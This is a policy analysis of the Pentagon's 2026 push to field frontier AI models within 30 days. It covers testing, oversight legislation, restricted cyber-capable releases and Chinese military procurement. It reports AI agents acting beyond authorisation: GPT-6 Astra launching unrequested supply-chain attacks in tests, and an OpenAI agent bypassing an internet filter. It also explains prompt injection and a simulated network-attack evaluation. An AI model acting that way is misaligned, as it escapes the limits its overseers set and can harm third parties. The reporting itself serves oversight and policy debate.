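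Hegseth argues that the Pentagon cannot work with models that are months or years old. CDAO, its AI office, must therefore agree with suppliers on a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The ability to meet this schedule will be "a primary procurement criterion" in future. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's note for contractors, expects competitions to depend more on how often a supplier updates its models and whether it supports unrestricted lawful use. The firm sees a conflict between such use and the guardrails that commercial developers normally apply.

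A purchasing criterion can speed up only what suppliers control, such as how soon they deliver a copy for a closed cloud. The Pentagon's own approval process will take as long as before unless the Pentagon changes it. On a generous reading, the word "enables" means that Hegseth wants the department to be able to field a model in 30 days, but an official may still decide to wait.

The rest of the memorandum gives officials reasons not to wait. CDAO must measure how quickly each project deploys AI and completes its operational cycle, and report the results monthly. CDAO also ranks a longer list of AI projects by "speed and impact". Funding will depend largely on data about usage and mission impact, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. None of these measures explicitly counts errors, although CDAO could include them under mission impact. A project leader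 who spends three weeks on extra tests falls three weeks behind in the next ranking, and people may not notice if the tests prevent an accident.

Michael must also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. The Pentagon's test manuals are department policy, so the board can waive them, and the memorandum does not require it to consult a tester first. In a speech three days later, which Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers."

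Finally, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His ultimatum to Anthropic expired on 27 February, more than four months before that deadline. The clause also affects testing, since suppliers set some usage limits because their models are unreliable at a task. Dario Amodei gave this reason for refusing lethal autonomous weapons. If the contract removes such a limit, the military has to discover the unreliability itself.

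### "The risks of imperfect alignment"

In the memorandum's most quoted line, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. In AI research, it means that a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend. An imperfectly aligned model might take an action nobody asked for, or report a failed task as finished. In offices, alignment also means agreement between departments. Hegseth may have meant that units should stop waiting for everyone to agree, since the line comes in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. Either way, he is asking officials to take more risk, and because he also counts tests among the blockers, his claim has to hold for the behaviour of models too.

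On a simple comparison, the Pentagon should field a new model at once if the benefit of using it during the time further tests would take is greater than the expected harm those tests would prevent. Suppose the tests would take *t* days, and using the new model instead of the old one is worth *b* a day. Let *q* be the probability that the tests reveal a serious fault that users would otherwise discover only after it had done harm worth *h*. The condition is then that *b* × *t* is greater than *q* × *h*.

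In a hypothetical case, 60 days of tests delay a model that would bring a benefit of $100,000 a day, so waiting costs $6 million. The tests have a one-in-fifty chance of catching a serious fault. If the model fills in travel forms and the fault would cost $1 million to put right, the tests are worth $20,000, and waiting is a waste. If the model helps to choose targets and the fault could do $1 billion of damage, the tests are worth $20 million, and the Pentagon should wait. In a war, the daily benefit could be high enough to justify using even the targeting model without waiting for the tests.

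Hegseth's claim is strongest where tests are poor. Test procedures for generative AI are still immature, so another two months of testing might reveal very little, and *q* would be close to zero. His claim is weaker if the model already in use is nearly as good as the new one, because *b* counts only the improvement. It is also weaker for a model with very many users, because a flaw in the model can cause the same mistake at every headquarters at once, while an officer's mistake may not be repeated by colleagues.

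The memorandum applies one ranking of risks to all of this, from office paperwork to the kill chain, and offers almost no evidence for it. Hegseth asserts that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that models become "smarter and more robust every day". He names no rival state or weapon, and no operation in which American troops suffered because a model arrived late. He also says the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating AI, which could mean it has some time to spare. A classified annex covers further projects and may contain evidence. Without an estimate of either risk, nobody outside the department can check the ranking, though an order to subordinates doesn't have to be justified the way a research paper's claims do.

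### What a test involves and how long it takes

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, concludes that existing processes cannot meet the 30-day target. Software approvals routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services the paper covers. The Army also needs a separate assessment for each setting, because approval for its office network does not cover disconnected devices in the field.

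The supplier has to build a separate version for GenAI.mil, and security tests of that version take up some of the time. DISA and the National Security Agency take part in the tests, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A former defence official who was involved called the process "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

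The Pentagon's AI test manual sets out three stages for testing the quality of the model's answers, which security tests do not measure. Testers examine the model by itself, then as part of the larger system, and then with real users in realistic conditions. They use the results to build an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. The manual excludes generative AI, so these stages are only a guide for testing a language model.

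How long this takes depends on how rare a failure the buyer wants to rule out. If a model passes *n* independent test cases without a failure, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model leaves out vital information in fewer than one summary in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 summaries with no such omission. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each one, that is 500 hours, or a little over a week for ten people, which fits within thirty days. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, testers need 300,000 summaries, which would take the same ten people about two and a half years to check. Another model could do some of the checking, but the testers would then have to test that model as well.

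An enemy can attack a model deliberately, for instance with a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a document that the model will read. Intelligence staff who feed captured papers into a language model give the enemy an easy way to try this. Courtney warns that the Pentagon handles security and performance separately, so a model could do well on realistic tasks and remain easy to manipulate. He wants deliberate attacks to be compulsory in every model's tests. He quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which admits that attackers currently have more and stronger methods than defenders.

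The Pentagon's experience since January fits his estimate better than Hegseth's target. Hegseth said in his speech that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month", but it arrived on 31 August, seven months late. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on 9 February that its model was coming to the portal. In June one of its managers expected to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026). Staff also got ChatGPT on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement.

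These delays overstate the problem a little. The 30-day criterion applies to future purchases, and both companies signed their contracts in 2025. A supplier's first model also takes longest because the company must first build the closed environment. Later versions could go much faster if the Pentagon approves the platform once and then checks only what has changed. OpenAI's next update is an early trial of this. On 31 August the portal offered a version called 5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon". In June, METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, another GPT-5.6 model. The portal was therefore probably more than 30 days behind on the day it added ChatGPT.

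### Fewer testers, and the rules that remain

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, before he set the target. In a memorandum of May 2025, he limited it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff of 94, and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that some of the office's work was redundant and not required by law.

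This argument has some merit. The military services run most operational tests themselves, while DOT&E approves plans for the largest programmes, watches the tests and reports to Congress. It might never have looked at a chatbot for office work. But the office also wrote the AI test manual, which still needs a part on generative AI. The cuts matter more for Maven, which the Pentagon has been turning into a permanent programme with new models inside it. The services want their own systems fielded, which gives them a reason to make tests too easy, and an outside office with few people will find it harder to notice when they do.

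The board cannot waive statutes, and Congress passed several that apply. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a security policy for AI that covers prompt injection, data leaks and tampering. It also requires a team to assess AI models across the department and write a common framework with performance standards and testing procedures. Courtney points out that the framework will come too late for the pace-setting projects.

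| Due | Requirement | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2026 | Speed metrics for the seven projects | Hegseth |
| 16 June 2026 | Security policy for AI systems | Congress |
| June 2026 | Team to assess AI models | Congress |
| 8 July 2026 | "Any lawful use" language in AI contracts | Hegseth |
| 9 July 2026 | First demonstrations of the seven projects | Hegseth |
| June 2027 | Common framework for testing models | Congress |

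Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, goes further than the statutes for the systems it covers. The January 2023 version requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and new tests when the system changes. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. If a weapon ran on a frontier model, each monthly update would count as a change, and the 30-day target would be very hard to meet. But the directive covers weapons that can select and engage targets, so it does not apply to a model that summarises reports or proposes targets for an officer to approve.

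The directive is also policy rather than statute, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. On a literal reading, Michael's board could also waive other parts of it. Hegseth does not mention the directive in his memorandum, though he orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. That guidance includes the five ethical principles of 2020, which require that military AI be reliable and that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In his speech he defined responsible AI more narrowly, as "objectively truthful" AI that the military uses securely and lawfully.

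### The case for speed

Hegseth is trying to solve a real problem. Long approvals leave soldiers with outdated models, however good the tests were. They can even produce worse evidence, because by the time testing ends, the testers know a great deal about a version that the supplier is about to withdraw.

Delay also leaves the old model's mistakes in place. Suppose the current model omits something important from 4 per cent of its summaries and its successor from 2 per cent. If the military produces 10,000 summaries a day, a 90-day delay means 18,000 more bad summaries, some of which could concern an ambush or a hospital. Critics who count the people that a rushed deployment might harm should also count those whom these omissions might harm. The supporters' argument holds only if the new model is better at the military's own tasks, which testers can find out in days by giving both models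 the same reports.

Early benefits are plausible in planning and paperwork. The Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers in the 18th Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete order for an exercise in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Military Times reported the claim but gave no measure of the order's quality. Even so, it is sensible to use a new model quickly for this kind of work, because officers read an order many times before anyone acts on it, and a mistake in an exercise mostly wastes time.

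Supporters also regard use in the field as the best test. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days, because no laboratory can reproduce everything that three million people will ask. A defence official told Vincent in August that the department must "experiment, iterate, and deploy" faster than its adversaries can adapt. Civilian developers work this way, and the Pentagon could start with 50 users, expand to 5,000, and return to the old version if something went wrong.

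Field use is a good way to find faults that are common and easy to see, such as a crash or a refusal. It is much less useful for finding omissions, because an analyst who reads only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out. It also will not reveal an enemy's best attack, because an opponent who discovers how to mislead a model has every reason to save the method for a war. Months of smooth operation in peacetime would then give the Pentagon false confidence. In targeting, the first sign of a fault may be a strike on the wrong building.

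Feedback also depends on people reporting what they see. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal for a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for soldiers and contractors who disclose them. Such a programme would make Hegseth's method work better, since he otherwise gets monthly figures on speed and usage with little other information to compare them with.

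Courtney proposes a compromise that keeps most of the speed. Automated checks would clear low-risk tools, such as chatbots and document summaries, in 72 hours. Aids for intelligence analysis and logistics would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. AI for targeting and weapons would go through the full assurance case. But the same frontier model can summarise leave requests or rank targets without modification, so the scheme would work only if the Pentagon certified each use separately and the platform stopped staff from using a model for anything it had not been certified to do.

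### GPT-6 Astra and the 30 days

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, so Hegseth's target fell on 3 October. That date is slightly uncertain because OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations, and to the general public several days later. OpenAI also restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to selected users, and it is unclear from the memorandum which version counts as "the latest".

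On 28 September, five days before the target, the UK AI Security Institute published a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), by the technology news site The Next Web, reports that the institute ran the model in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through a supplier's software or services. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

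The result matters for agents that can act on a network, which two of the seven pace-setting projects are meant to produce. If a cyber unit's agent strayed onto a neutral country's network, it could cause a diplomatic crisis. The figure does not mean that Astra would attack somebody in three out of ten military uses, because an officer who asks a chatbot to shorten a report gives it no tools for an attack, and the commercial version has filters. The result matters more if the Pentagon asks for weaker filters, as its request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" suggests it might.

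In the institute's test, the newer model misbehaved more than four times as often as the older one. Hegseth expects newer models to be more robust, and on many measures they are, but the Pentagon cannot assume that replacing last month's model makes its systems safer. It would have to run a test like the institute's to find out.

If the Pentagon learned of the result only from the publication, it had five days to decide whether the result mattered, repeat the test on its own version and agree changes with OpenAI. It may well have known earlier, because the institute tested Astra before release, governments can share such findings privately, and OpenAI's contract provides for forecasts of the risks of its coming models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump, in an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme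 for early access. Under it, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. With the full 30 days of early access, the Pentagon would have had about 60 days for Astra instead of 30.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon was using Astra by 3 October. Three days before the rollout began, GenAI.mil still offered GPT-5.4 Terra, with GPT-5.6 Terra still to come, so Astra probably did not reach the portal within the month. Whether it was in use on the classified networks is harder to judge, because the department discloses little about the versions it runs there. If the Pentagon missed the target, the slow approval process that Hegseth wants to abolish gave it time to read the institute's findings.

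### When the developer stops

OpenAI itself slowed down that month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in one of the company's training runs got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

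On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

The 30-day deadline in Hegseth's memorandum starts when a model is publicly released. GPT-6.1 Astra never was, so the Pentagon missed no deadline and had no claim to the model under the memorandum. A cautious developer can therefore delay the Pentagon's access, even though the department insists on deciding for itself how much risk to take. A supplier can hold a model back for six months to make it safer and still meet the criterion, as long as it delivers within 30 days of release.

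The memorandum's wider aim does create some pressure not to pause. Hegseth wants "the latest and greatest" models for soldiers, and a department with several suppliers can move its work to whichever has released a newer model. OpenAI would then lose military business by pausing, unless its competitors paused too. Pentagon orders are small beside OpenAI's commercial income, so losing them alone would hardly change its decision, but it would add to the pressure from civilian customers.

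A pause is more awkward when the model is already in use. OpenAI's statement covered inference with tools, which means running a model that can search, execute code or operate other programs. The press mainly understood the statement as announcing a halt to training, and it is unclear whether the pause affected any customer. If a developer did withdraw such a function for safety reasons, a headquarters that had built agents on it would need an older version of the model ready to use. Hegseth's memorandum sets no deadline for removing a faulty model, although it sets one for installing a new model. It also requires modular designs, which would let staff replace the model without rebuilding everything around it.

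### Senate bill S. 5601

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to require the largest AI suppliers to report security problems and worrying behaviour in their models to the Pentagon. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September, the day after the British institute published its Astra results. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) drew attention to the bill in October, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) gives its number and main terms.

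The bill covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill's reach depends largely on how the Pentagon would count a contract's worth, because the July 2025 agreements have ceilings above $100 million but actual spending may be far below that.

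Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the defence secretary would have to issue rules under which these companies disclose:

- who has access to their models' trained parameters, and how they vet staff and prevent theft;
- any break-in, sabotage or suspected espionage that affects their models;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions.

They would have to confirm every 90 days that the information was still correct. They would report an acute risk to national security within 72 hours, and a significant weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days of establishing that it was significant. After a report of an acute risk, the secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

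Gillibrand worries that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks is more concerned about spies. In a 7 October letter to Hegseth, reported in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, Banks warned that a disloyal employee could steal a model or build a hidden weakness into it. He cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage that benefited businesses in China, but did not claim that anyone had infiltrated the Pentagon's current suppliers.

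Under S. 5601, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the Pentagon about Astra's unrequested attacks within a week of recognising that they mattered. The Pentagon could still have fielded the model the next day, because the bill sets no minimum test or waiting period. Its guidance on insider threats is voluntary. Officials would learn more under the bill, but this would help only if they had the time and staff to act on the information.

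Other bills would restrict the 30-day target more directly. The HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require formal reviews before the Pentagon develops or fields AI weapon systems, and again after significant changes to the AI, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. A House bill of 10 November, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a powerful model before its developer may release it, with a possible 30-day extension. That approach might suit the Pentagon, because the government would have its security results before the 30 days for fielding began.

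S. 5601 is still in the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its provisions are more likely to pass as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, and Banks told Fox that he had worked on similar language there. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the authorisation bill had passed the House and the Senate committee by mid-October. The midterm elections then gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from January. On 1 December, lawmakers were still trying to add new chip export controls to the final text, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with the defence budget, on which the parties are far from agreement. If S. 5601 does not pass in some form before the current Congress ends in early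 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

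## Cyber-capable models released to a few users

The House bill of 10 November would give the NSA access to a powerful model 30 days before the public. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given selected users longer head starts, although no law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers but reserved its full cyber capabilities for selected users. These releases are the closest existing cases to a state's exclusive use of a frontier model.

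### What the developers held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Its hacking skill comes from a broader ability to understand and change complex software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, so this dangerous skill is hard to leave out. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, to give these defenders a head start.

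In June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It sold Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, and gave Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber filters, to its existing partners.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for Astra. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that expert testers using the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI therefore rated Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. Some cybersecurity customers got the model before other paying customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) adds that OpenAI is releasing the advanced functions in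 stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

| Release | Open to ordinary customers | Kept for selected users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Nothing | The whole model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Fable 5, with cyber filters | Mythos 5, without those filters |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | A version limited to defensive uses | Advanced cyber functions |

It is unclear which governments received Astra's advanced functions, though much more is public about who had Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gave only vetted researchers, companies and government partners unrestricted access to its cyber models. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release.

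### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives one measure of the capability that excluded users could not access. The institute built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

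A success rate of three in ten is still useful to an attacker, because a model can try again. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already given it access. The result is little evidence of whether it could attack a well-defended military network.

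In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the increase. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier one had failed to finish.

### Which governments had Mythos

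The NSA was using Mythos Preview by 19 April, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The order to remove Anthropic's products gave Pentagon components, including the NSA, until 1 September, so the NSA was not necessarily breaking it. But the agency was adopting a new model from a company that the Pentagon was describing in court as a danger.

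Axios did not establish what the NSA used the model for. Other organisations mostly used it to search their own networks for flaws, which has little to do with the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a claim that the agency was using Mythos for attacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Anthropic restricted the model for the sake of defence, but if the claim is true, one state was also using it for offence. That use would not contradict Anthropic's policy for its earlier government models, which allowed offensive cyber operations.

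Other American agencies had to wait for access to Mythos, and could be as badly placed as foreign ones. *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that CISA, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access on 21 April. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly examining the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for it. The federal chief information officer had emailed departments about possible access, but an official said the email did not grant any, according to *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that in June, technology leaders at several agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model.

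Britain had access almost from the start. The institute tested the model in April, and the NSA's British counterparts said they could use it through the institute.

The European Union had less success in getting access. The European Commission asked for weeks without result, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said the Commission would use its enforcement powers, which began in August, to obtain access if necessary.

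Around 1 June Anthropic agreed to let ENISA into the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides had not yet agreed on how ENISA would keep the model secure when the US government intervened. ENISA probably did not yet have access, although The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it, along with NATO, among the bodies that lost access. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported.

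### How Washington narrowed access

At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the first 50. Officials feared misuse, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The second objection was unrelated to safety, because the government was asking Anthropic to limit other customers so that its own agencies got better service.

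On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and revealed only capabilities that other public models already had. But it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

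The Commerce Department restored access for American organisations first. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for about 100 that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still "coordinating" with the government over its foreign partners. Mythos 5 was therefore available only to organisations in one country for at least four days, the closest any frontier model is known to have come to national exclusivity. The exclusivity was incomplete because the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which foreign partners who had not yet upgraded may have kept.

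Parts of the NSA, an American intelligence agency, also lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

### How a safety measure becomes a national advantage

Anthropic picked its first partners largely for the software they maintain. American companies make much of the world's most widely used software, so a list drawn up for safety was mainly American. Foreigners still benefit from some of the work. If Microsoft repairs a flaw that Mythos found, German and Chinese ministries that install the update get the same protection as American agencies.

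A state whose own agencies hold the model can examine software that nobody else uses, such as a tax office's own database. No outside partner will do this for the states left out. An intelligence agency can also use the model to find flaws in rivals' systems, keep them secret and exploit them until somebody else finds and repairs them. Other governments cannot tell whether the agency is repairing flaws or keeping them for attacks, so they have reason to prepare for attacks. A restriction meant to make everyone safer can therefore contribute to a security dilemma.

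Exclusive supply under contract would differ from these releases in two ways. First, a state that had bought exclusivity could hold the developer to its promise, whereas Anthropic was free to add partners unless the government stopped it. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic had expanded the programme to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June. Second, no state is known to have paid to exclude others. Anthropic instead offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, mainly to its partners. The releases therefore provide no evidence of what exclusivity would cost or how long a developer would honour such a deal.

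The June order excluded foreign users without the government having to pay for a contract. But it was crude, because it also cut off American defenders from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and it lasted only 18 days. To make such an exclusion last by law, a government would need developers to verify their users' nationality and would have to accept the loss of the developers' foreign sales.

### Time to repair and the states left out

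The best argument for a restricted release is that software flaws take longer to fix than to exploit. Anthropic found that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. If everyone had received the model on the same day, criminals could have started at once, while each software company was still working through its own list of flaws to fix. Willison (2026), an outside software developer, accepted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the industry needed time to prepare.

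Some of the partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). But the partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the partners repaired. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much the delay improved security. The restriction was also breached on the day Anthropic announced it, when a few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission.

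Some American officials doubted Anthropic's motives. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), one accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using a "cyber weapon" to find friends in government. Anthropic could profit from its warning, but the institute's tests support at least part of it.

European critics accepted that the model was dangerous, but concluded that more governments should have it. They argued that if attackers will soon have similar tools, a government without the model cannot find its own weak points in time. One critic told The Parliament Magazine that selective distribution creates a "bottleneck for access to this power" and affects Europe's sovereignty over technology. After the June order, French leaders called for more support for the French AI developer Mistral, and members of the European Parliament questioned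 Europe's reliance on American models at a hearing on 14 July, as IAPP reported.

The complaint is strongest for agencies such as ENISA and CISA, whose job is cyber defence. A developer can vet these few agencies, and each can pass warnings to thousands of organisations. Every new user adds some risk of a leak, and ENISA still had to agree on security terms. Those concerns justify a delay of weeks while the agency secures the model, but not letting a private company, and later a single government, decide alone which countries' defenders get access first.

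### How soon others caught up

A competitor released a comparable model within about five weeks. By mid-May the institute had found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its forecast of how fast cyber capabilities would grow, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The newer Mythos still scored higher. In June the research group Epoch AI reported sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that the safeguards and early repairs worked.

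Ordinary customers got Fable 5, a model with general ability comparable to that of Mythos, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI still reserve full cyber functions for vetted users. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for research on software flaws, on 5 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). By 1 December Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams that pass its checks, nearly eight months after the first partners received Mythos Preview. The length of the head start therefore depends on what a ministry needs, since a comparable general model took weeks to arrive and access to the unfiltered cyber functions took months, even for many American agencies.

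Competition also gave excluded governments another possible supplier. While Anthropic was refusing the Commission access, OpenAI shared its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the Commission's AI Office and offered it to European governments and businesses. One developer's restriction therefore does little to limit access once a competitor has a similar model. But OpenAI is also an American company, so an export order like the one of 12 June could have blocked access to its model as well.

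## China's military purchases and the length of an American lead

An order like the one of 12 June, which stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners, can leave a European ministry without a model, but it has much less effect on a military that runs downloaded models. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), asks for systems that run on downloadable models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The length of an American lead therefore depends on how soon these developers match the newest American model and how quickly each military puts its own model to use.

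### Thousands of small requests

Most public evidence about Chinese purchases comes from notices in which the PLA invites bids or names the winners. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected the largest published sets of these notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024, which covered drones, virtual-reality equipment and data storage as well as language models. They read a large share of the requests about command, intelligence and targeting. They did not count the requests of each kind, because many involve several techniques and others give too little detail.

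Some of the requests are for software to support decisions at the highest level by collecting news, social media posts and business data and predicting unrest or political tension. In requests closer to combat, one unit wanted to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests are for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few are for assessing damage after a strike. Many concern ships and submarines, which would matter in a war over Taiwan. Much of this work resembles what Maven does for the American military, and a frontier model is only a small part of it.

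Budgets are mostly small, and many contracts require delivery within three to six months. Probasco and her colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many cheap systems and expecting some to fail. But many requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new companies.

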